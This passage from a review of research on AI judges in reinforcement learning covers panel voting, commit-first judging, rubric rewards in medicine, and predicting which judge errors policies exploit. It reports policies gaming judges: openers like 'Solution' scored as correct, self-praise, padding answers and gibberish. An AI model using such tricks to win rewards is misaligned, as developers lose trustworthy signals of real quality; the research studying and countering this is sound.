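Zhou gives a mathematical reason why panels fail. Suppose each answer has a plausibility $s$, and judge $i$ accepts it with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises. Given $s$, the judges decide independently. The panel can use any monotone rule, meaning that an extra vote to accept never turns acceptance into rejection, as long as it accepts when all the judges do. Majority voting and unanimity both qualify. Then

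$$\Pr(\text{panel accepts} \mid s) \ge \prod_i q_i(s),$$

because the panel accepts at least whenever every judge does. If the policy can write answers plausible enough to bring every $q_i(s)$ close to 1, the product also approaches 1. With three judges that each accept 95% of such answers, any rule of this kind accepts at least 86%, and at 99% each it accepts at least 97%. Correctness does not appear anywhere in the formula, so the result applies to wrong answers too.

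A second result is that, averaged over all answers, judges accept unanimously at least as often as they would if they were independent. The GSM8K panel fits this prediction, with 55% unanimous acceptance against 47% for independent judges. So does a separate test on computer programs, described below, in which all three judges accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate for independent judges.

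The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on whether judges follow one signal. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) offers some evidence that they do. Its nine judges, from seven families, had an average error correlation of 0.39 and carried about as much information as two independent judges. Zhou's three judges had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 on the wrong answers.

But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports less uniform results. The average correlation was 0.56 among three leading models from different providers, and only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. If both groups closely followed the same signal, answers that fool a strong judge should usually fool a weak one too, and the correlation between the groups should be much higher. Hossain and colleagues also describe errors confined to a subgroup of judges, which a single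 signal does not capture.

So one common signal is an idealisation, and it fits some panels better than others. But neither study tested answers from a model trained to make them convincing, and such training may push answers towards whatever weaknesses the judges share. The argument also depends on every judge's acceptance rate approaching 1. A judge that can tell the answer is wrong breaks that condition, and under a unanimity rule one such judge is enough to reject the answer.

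### Committing to an answer first

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write down its own answer in a fixed format first, then accept the candidate only if the two match. The candidate can stay visible to the judge throughout.

Even when told to recompute the answer and reject when unsure, the 4B judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, and its own answer was right 97% of the time. This audit covered 128 questions, of which the policy got roughly 90 wrong, so 1.2% is about one accepted wrong answer. On the full test set, Zhou hid the candidate answer until the judge had solved the problem and got similar false-positive rates (1.2% and 1.0%). The judge still accepted 97% of right answers. Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate also fell, to 3.5%.

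There is a simple bound behind this. Let $S$ be the judge's committed answer and $A$ a wrong candidate. The judge accepts only if $S = A$, which requires $S$ to be wrong as well. If seeing the candidate has no influence on $S$, then

$$f \le 1 - \text{solve accuracy},$$

where solve accuracy is the share of problems that the judge solves without help. The 4B model solves 93%, which gives a bound of 0.07. Strictly, the accuracy should be measured on the questions that the policy got wrong, which may be harder. Even if all the judge's mistakes fell on that 80% of questions, the bound would rise only to about 0.09.

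The rate of 0.719 under the recompute instructions is far above either figure, so the candidate must have influenced the judge. Zhou also uses the excess over the bound, $0.719 - 0.07 = 0.649$, to calculate that at least $2 \times 0.649^2 = 0.84$ nats, or 1.2 bits, of information pass from the candidate to the verdict. The judge could solve these problems, but it did not use that ability when it was shown an answer.

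The remedy also prevented a false gain when used as a training reward. Zhou repeated the loop with a judge that solved each problem before seeing the candidate answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 0.65 to 0.89. Accuracy again stayed flat.

### When the judge cannot solve the task

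The bound is only useful if the judge is good at the task. A judge that solves 30% of the problems could accept up to 70% of wrong answers without violating the bound, if the judge makes the same mistakes as the policy.

Zhou tested this on code, using best-of-N selection instead of training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and hidden unit tests checked which ones worked. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. When the same model picked the best of 16, the gap was 0.588, although the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

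Committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for the 8B judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A 14B judge that committed first had a gap of 0.225, about the same as the 8B judge's. Even for capable judges, the remedy was much weaker on code than on school mathematics. Two correct programs can look quite different, so the judge can't just check for an exact match.

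The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. On the same programs, a Llama judge understated the true pass rate by 0.106 under a strict prompt and overstated it by 0.722 under a lenient one.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the remedy in a setting closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight Python functions in each of 12 rounds, and the best two from each round became the starting point for the next. Half of a function's score came from tests available during the search, and half came from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, using a standard template from the evaluation package DeepEval. Gozel counted a function as gamed if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests.

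When the task was to merge overlapping intervals, 90 of the 96 functions were gamed in one run and 93 in another. The gamed functions wrongly merged intervals that do not touch, such as (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. With the commit-first rule, none were gamed in either run.

The other informative task was parsing durations written as text. Here the commit-first rule increased the number of gamed functions from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed text and scored 0.667 on the hidden tests. In one run, the functions settled at the same score while the evaluator reported 0.99. In the other, they recovered to 0.958.

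As an easy check, Gozel suggests having the judge attempt the task and scoring its attempts with hidden tests. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. These results point to the duration task as the risky one, but they also suggest that the success on intervals was partly luck. The judge commits to a single solution before scoring begins, and with a solve rate near one in three, it could easily have committed to a wrong one.

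A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task in all three attempts. As an ordinary judge on that task, it accepted only 4 of 96 gamed functions. A unanimous panel that included Haiku would probably have rejected most of the functions that Opus wrongly accepted, which is the exception to Zhou's argument about votes. Haiku's results also show that a more capable model is not always the better judge for a particular task.

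The four tasks are small, two were too easy to show any effect, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Still, the failure on durations is what we would expect from the bound. Gozel also checked the default templates of eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant templates uses the commit-first rule, and nine use the recompute instruction that failed in Zhou's test.

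Majority-vote training is the extreme case because the judge and the policy make the same errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained this way on AIME25, a set of competition math problems. Nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and the model's accuracy fell to zero.

### How far Zhou's result extends

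Zhou deliberately kept accuracy in the main experiment low, near 0.20, by turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning and requiring a short answer in a fixed format. Without these restrictions, the same model can solve most of the problems. The gap was small at high accuracy, where the ceiling leaves little room for one.

This choice also makes the remedy look more effective than it is. The judge could solve 93% of the problems that the policy usually got wrong, because the judge and policy worked under different conditions. Zhou expects the danger to be greatest when a policy is near the limit of its abilities and its accuracy is low for natural reasons. But a judge of similar ability would also be near its limit, so committing first would protect much less.

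False gains didn't appear in every run either. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five seeds and 256 audit questions per seed. In three seeds the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. The answers also got longer. In the other two seeds the pass rate fell by 1 and 5 points, and the false-positive rate did not rise.

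A Qwen3-4B judge that had no part in the Gemma training gave matching results. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.35 to 0.62 and 0.64 on answers from two of the inflated runs, but was 0.31 on answers from an uninflated run. When it solved the problems first, its rate on the inflated runs was at most 0.01. Some of that improvement may come from longer reasoning, since the solving judge had reasoning enabled and a limit of 2,048 tokens, while an ordinary judge in this replication had 256.

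### A loop in which self-judging worked

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, got real gains from a similar loop, which they call RLSR (reinforcement learning from self reward). They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO, using a fixed copy of the same model as the judge. One task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, $(7 \times 3) - 2$ is a solution. A program checked the answers independently of the judge.

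With the best of four judge prompts, which was the most explicit about what to check, performance rose by about 20% over the baseline, the same as when the program supplied the reward. Under the other three prompts, the policy learned to exploit the judge, and the judge's reward rose without a matching rise in correct answers.

The judge also worked reasonably well on simple integrals, with false-positive and false-negative rates of around 10%. The model got about 54% of these right at the start, so by the formula above the gap would be $0.46 \times 0.1 - 0.54 \times 0.1$, or about −0.01. The two kinds of error almost cancel. The false-positive rate rose gradually during training. After training on 9,000 generated practice problems, the model scored 43% on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest, an 8% improvement over the untrained model. The exam has only 20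 questions.

The tasks probably explain most of the difference from Zhou's result. Checking a Countdown answer takes a few steps of arithmetic, and checking an integral takes differentiation, which is usually easier than integration. A GSM8K answer is a number, and the surest way to check it is to solve the problem again. Simonds and colleagues also showed the judge only the final answer, so the policy couldn't influence the verdict with persuasive working. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

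He and colleagues found a similar result on Countdown with two small Qwen3 models. The models' verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of truly correct answers kept rising throughout. The prompt mattered here too, as the smaller base model learned with only one of two judge prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions learned with both.

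A judge doesn't need to be better than the policy at solving problems if checking answers is easy enough. Simonds and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the Integration Bee exam, to judge a model that scored 50% before training and 67% after. If GPT-4o had committed to its own answer before judging, it would have rejected correct answers to every practice problem it could not solve itself.

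## Training on rubric scores in medicine and science

Medical advice has no answer key, and a judge can't check it by writing its own answer and looking for a match, because two good answers may share hardly a sentence. Rubrics are meant to make checking easier by replacing one overall judgment with many small ones.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical formula. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion describes the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

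$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, and the rubric has three criteria:

- Says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent medical care (+9)
- States the temperature that counts as a fever (+6)
- Recommends aspirin (−5)

Answer A gives the temperature, omits the urgent advice about young babies and doesn't recommend aspirin, so it scores (6 + 5)/20 = 0.55. Answer B gives the urgent advice but no temperature, and scores (9 + 5)/20 = 0.70. Now suppose A also tells the parent to "seek help if you are worried", and the judge counts this as the urgent advice. A's reward rises to 1. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so training now favours A, although it still lacks the most important advice.

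A perfectly accurate judge would prevent that mistake, but not others. An answer can satisfy all three criteria and still give the wrong dose of a painkiller, or put the urgent advice after two pages of other material. The rubric has no criterion for either problem, so the answer still earns 1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) argues for distinguishing judge error from rubric error, because a better judge fixes only judge error.

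### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their experiment to separate the two. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Every prompt had its own rubric. They trained twice on each subject, changing only the judge.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. It was too lenient more often than too strict, especially in science, where it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly refused 4.4%. The weak judge is also much cheaper to run.

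The panel took no part in training. It re-graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts per subject at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Because the panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, any difference between its scores and the judge's comes from the judging.

To track exploited errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just learned. Let $N$ be 1 for a criterion that the training judge credits at this checkpoint but did not credit at the last one, and let $J$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

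$$\frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N},$$

where the sums run over all prompts and criteria. If the policy has gained new credits worth 40 points since the last checkpoint, and the whole panel rejects 26 points' worth, the rate is 65%.

Under the weak judge, the rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward rose steeply, while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine under the weak judge again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

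The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy is not exploiting the judge more. The policy's answers vary from one checkpoint to the next, so some criteria gain and lose credit by chance. Once real progress slows, these chance changes make up a larger share of the new credits, which can raise the rate.

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, provides separate evidence of harm. Mahmoud and colleagues used 1,000 of the conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end.

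The panel is also an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to passes and fails. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge was therefore about as accurate as the models that audited it, and its exploitation rate may look low partly because it shares errors with them, as in Zhou's panels. The weak judge scored only four to six points below the strong one on these ordinary answers, which gave little indication of how much their exploitation rates would differ during training.

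### How judges misread a rubric

Across the four runs, the training judges credited 53,447 criteria that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each error, then had a smaller model sort the explanations into categories.

In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. One criterion required at least three items, each with an explanation, and the judge gave full credit for several relevant examples. In 35%, the judge assumed something the answer didn't say, for instance by crediting a recommendation that lacked the required explanation of why it was necessary. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. For example, one rubric requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and a judge making this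 kind of error might accept any remark about how blood changes in pregnancy.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that checking rubrics is difficult in general, not just for one model.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether judges credit content that isn't there. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, deleting the required content lowered the rate by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements, so training against such a judge gives a policy little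 reward for learning the content.

Their remedy has the judge score each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it, then counts only the lowest of the three scores. Combined with regular rubric revisions and a reward for including specific facts, this raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, by 6 to 20 points over ordinary rubric training. Because accuracy was measured against known answers, this is good evidence of a real gain, but the combined result doesn't show how much the stricter scoring contributed.

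### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the panel of three models compare the medical model trained under the strong judge with the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. With training, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. Average answer length nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

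A possible reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, these criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. During training, the share of criteria for containing something that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and avoidance fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

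These figures are correlations, as Mahmoud and colleagues note. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) goes further, describing an experiment that kept the criteria but changed how they add up. In a weighted sum, an answer that misses the vital advice can make up the points by satisfying several easy criteria. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured "appropriateness", the score on physician-written criteria not used in training. Ordinary rubric training cut it from 54.1 to 26.0. When the same criteria counted only in groups, with every criterion in a group required for any credit, appropriateness ended at 34.9. Limiting the length of answers made them 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness, which was 27.1. No version that changed how the criteria add up came close to the untrained model's 54.1.

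### Which verdict deserves more trust

The judges giving the rubric-free verdict in effect had a short rubric of their own, which put long answers at a disadvantage. Their instructions were to "pay special attention to factual correctness" and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. They also had to rate conciseness before giving an overall score.

The result also depends on the prompts. On HealthBench conversations, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and the rubric-free judges preferred the original on 57% of the prompts that had a clear winner under both methods. Answers that met more criteria contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims overall. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how much of the rubric an answer satisfied.

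In medicine, the physician-written criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* remove much of the doubt. They are specific to medicine and don't depend on an AI model's general preferences, although an AI model applied them. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text. Over the same training, the ordinary rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The rubric-free verdict is therefore more trustworthy here, though neither study had clinicians compare the two models' answers directly.

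The case is weaker in science. Mahmoud and colleagues found that overall quality there dropped by only 0.31 points out of 7 under the strong judge. Removing the rubric doesn't give a single, dependable standard. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that one rubric-free judge preferred the untrained science model in 1% of comparisons and another in 90%.

Adjusting for length can also change how leading models compare. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on the hard part of HealthBench with and without an adjustment that penalizes answers over 2,000 characters and rewards shorter ones. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol score 38.3 and 38.6 without the adjustment, but 32.0 and 41.2 with it.

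### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and then calculated how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

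$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If a typical token has probability 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is $\ln 0.4 - \ln 0.5 = -0.22$. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in front of it.

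The idea is that a policy will move towards its own rubric-guided answers if it learns to meet the criteria, but drift elsewhere if it learns to exploit the judge. This only works if the rubric-guided answers stay good throughout training. In the medical run under the weak judge they did, with panel scores between 0.75 and 0.83. Without the rubric in view, the policy never scored above 0.38, so showing the rubric to the untrained model raised the score far more than training on it did.

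In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical run under the weak judge, both peaked at step 250. The training judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end of every run, so it was no help in deciding when to stop training. Longer answers don't explain the result, since answer length grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

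Stopping at the gap's peak had a modest practical benefit in these runs. Across three policy sizes, the checkpoint it selected scored at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint on the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when relying on the training judge.

The signal measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it also can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but the rubric-free judges still preferred the original model.

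### Judges with known biases

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created runs where both could be measured. They took the rubric score from one judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a rigid layout, well-wishing phrases and self-praise. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the total and tracked the score without the bonus.

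They tried each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of tasks that test how well a model follows instructions. They defined the start of hacking as the point when the bonus had clearly made the two scores diverge and the feature had become common in the highest-scoring answers.

| Training set | Feature with a bonus | Start of hacking (step) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
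| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid layout | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Well-wishing phrases | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on HealthBench. Exploiting a bias therefore left the model worse than before training in four of the six runs, and lost most of the possible gain in the other two. Self-praise took longest to appear on both training sets and did the most damage. Features that already tended to accompany good answers early in training appeared soonest.

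No hacking appeared in the other two combinations, well-wishing phrases on VerInstruct and rigid layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them in the time available. A judge can therefore have a large bias that goes undetected in one training run but might show up in a longer one.

Self-praise also arises without an artificial bonus. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers containing claims that they were correct, which could earn high scores from the judge. The team regraded these answers with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for every content criterion marked as satisfied.

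Wang and colleagues then built an AI agent to find where hacking begins. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what changed, and searches for the step where the change began. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs, and it cost about five cents per run. Two simpler monitors, which looked separately at a few answers from each of 16 fixed steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

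All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one added bias, and its effect on the text was fairly visible. An answer that subtly overstates the evidence for a treatment would be harder to spot. The agent doesn't correct the reward, so developers still have to work out what to change.

### Hiding some of the criteria

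In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make judges harder to exploit by removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so comparing them stays fair. A trick that satisfies a single criterion then raises the reward only on some steps, while an answer that is better in many ways keeps most of its advantage.

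They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to test questions with rubrics that the policy had never trained on. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so using it for every training answer would have been impractical.

Without dropout, the two judges' scores for the largest medical model rose together until about step 240. The second judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the second judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues base their case on how the curves separate, not on the size of the gap, because a constant difference in strictness could not make one curve fall while the other rises.

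The table gives the second judge's average score late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject | Model size | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

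Dropout never lowered the average, but most of these figures come from a single run. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical model's run with half the criteria hidden, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than training without dropout. Differences between runs can therefore be as large as any of the gains in medicine. The 8B science model's gains of six to seven points are more convincing, but those runs also need repeating.

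A rubric may also state the same requirement several times. One in the medical set has a criterion for explaining that loose ligaments put young children at risk of an elbow injury, and another for using the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If the method hides each criterion independently half the time, it hides both on only about a quarter of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria as a block, which raised the second judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, for the 4B medical model, is measured against the weaker of its two ordinary dropout runs. Block dropout scored slightly lower than the better run.

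Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With half the criteria hidden, the 8B science model still lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, the criteria that the training judge credited and the second judge rejected still made up 37% of all criteria, down from 40%. The peak score was much the same with or without dropout (31.5% and 31.2% for the 8B medical model). A developer with a second judge could therefore get most of the benefit by stopping training at the peak.

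Hiding criteria also cannot add ones that the rubric never had. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes this criticism of training-time remedies in general and proposes repairing the rubrics before training starts.

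## Predicting which judge error a model will exploit

Some AI judges accept answers that contain no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct. The judge had the right answer in its prompt and only needed to compare the policy's response with it.

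They then gave a range of judges ten meaningless answers, from a blank space to "Let's solve this problem step by step", on questions from five benchmarks. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 81% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12%. On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed closely with people's, so a routine check would have missed the problem. Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem in two smaller judges by adding 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to the judges' training data. Those judges accepted less than 1% of the meaningless answers.

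Tests of this kind are static probes, meaning they measure a judge's verdicts on a fixed list of bad answers. But a policy doesn't necessarily exploit every error that a probe reveals. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using an AI judge to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. When probed, one judge, a small DeepSeek model, accepted 24% of answers made of empty symbols and 21% of gibberish answers, but the policy never exploited either error.

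Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned this judge to make it more accurate. Among the answers rejected by the rules, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. But around step 450 of training against the improved judge, the policy began to write a single "{" or long stretches of nonsense, and the reward surged. This was hard to predict from the probes, in which the improved judge accepted 30% of empty-symbol answers, only six percentage points more than the original judge, and half as much gibberish as the original.

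Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. That doesn't fully explain the difference, since training against the improved judge started from the same policy.

### Why a policy may never find an error

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads under natural selection. Suppose a pattern appears in a share $p$ of the policy's answers. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor, and these factors average 1 over all answers. If they average $\bar\omega$ over the answers that contain the pattern, its share changes by

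$$\Delta p = p\,(\bar\omega - 1).$$

If $p$ is zero, the pattern can't spread, however generous the judge is. If $p$ is tiny, it spreads slowly at first.

How much an exploited error harms accuracy depends on what other behavior comes with the rewarded pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using an exact checker altered to also accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly correct working, and true accuracy levelled off below what training with the unaltered checker achieved. When the word was "python", the model wrote code that it could not run and made up the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

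They repeated the experiment with many short phrases. Phrases that were common at the start and tended to come with wrong answers caused a collapse. Rare phrases could spread if they came with right answers, but died out if they came with wrong ones, because the checker still rewarded correct answers without them. The biases that Wang and colleagues planted in rubric judges followed a similar pattern. On the instruction-following tasks, the particular words that took hold soonest were about equally common in good and poor answers early in training. The odds of self-praise, which took longest to take hold, were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones.

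The checker's overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept answers within a set distance of the right one, and accuracy levelled off. When they allowed this tolerance on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer errors at the start of training, but final accuracy was lower.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the policy's habits and the judge's errors in one number, which they call exposure. If the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, the exposure of a pattern is

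$$N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is therefore the number of undeserved rewards per step that the pattern should earn when training begins.

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. It produces pattern A 3% of the time, and the judge accepts A 60% of the time, so A earns $256 \times 0.03 \times 0.6 \approx 4.6$ rewards per step. It produces pattern B 1% of the time, and the judge accepts B 90% of the time, so B earns about 2.3. A static probe would rank B as the worse flaw, but exposure predicts that the policy will exploit A first, assuming a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before it becomes common.

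To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They studied 14 patterns, nearly all from Huang and colleagues' probes, including lone symbols, gibberish, fake system messages and bare claims that the answer is correct. The model almost never produces these by itself, and only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of them.

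Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them. They rotated these amounts across three versions of the model, so a pattern that was rare in one was common in another. This separated how often the model produces a pattern from how often the judge accepts it.

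Lyu and colleagues measured both rates before training and recorded the exposures. They then trained the policy for 300 steps with GRPO, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, compared final answers with the answer key. At each evaluation, they measured the share of test outputs that showed a given pattern, were wrong and passed the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once that share had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

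The 36 main runs used seven judges, and the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of these runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy produced it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs, and was the one the policy produced most often in only two. In five runs it was highest on neither measure.

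These 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three versions of the policy. The false-positive rate also predicts well which patterns the policy exploits at all. Ranking patterns by this rate puts an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Exposure helps most in predicting which of several frequent judge errors the policy will exploit.

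It also gives a rough date. The step $t$ at which the policy began to exploit a pattern with exposure $x$ followed

$$\ln t = 5.64 - 1.03 \ln x,$$

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the time. For patterns A and B above, the formula gives steps 58 and 119.

### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues fitted that formula to the main runs, so they tested it on ten new ones, recording each prediction before training.

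Six of these runs started from a policy with only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The policy produced one pattern more often, and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows three of the runs, one for each pair of patterns.

| Judge | Planted pattern | Produced | Accepted | Exposure | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
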